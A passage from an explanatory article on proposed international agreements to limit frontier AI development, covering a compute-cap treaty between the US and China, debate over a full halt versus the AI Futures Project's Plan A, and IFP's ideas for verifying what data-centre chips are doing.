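The limits apply to every developer, so the treaty would still work if the leading company changed. They would also stop small but capable projects that many existing laws miss. For example, they would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This is its most intrusive part, because inspectors would have to watch what thousands of researchers were working on.

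Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead. They think a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next developer reached the same point. They therefore want the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, using benefits, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures.

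The treaty's main assumption is that Washington and Beijing would agree if their leaders understood the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and building confidence, then tightening the limits as support grows. In 2026, President Trump publicly rejected slowing down. The treaty also gives the two countries the first seats on its governing council. If a developer in a third country took the lead before the treaty was signed, the council would need that country as a member from the start.

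The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete halt because it doubts that a halt would last, and thinks even a well-run one could collapse within a decade or so and start another race. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can be confident of making superintelligence safe on a fixed schedule. The choice therefore depends on whether the agreement or the safety research is more likely to fail.

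Both agreements need inspectors who can find out what another country's chips are doing without learning its secrets. IFP describes several possible methods, including measuring a data centre's power use and rerunning a small sample of its work to check that the results match. Governments could develop these methods before they choose an agreement or know which of them will be ahead when they sign it. IFP says barely 50 people in the world are working on the problem, even by optimistic counts.
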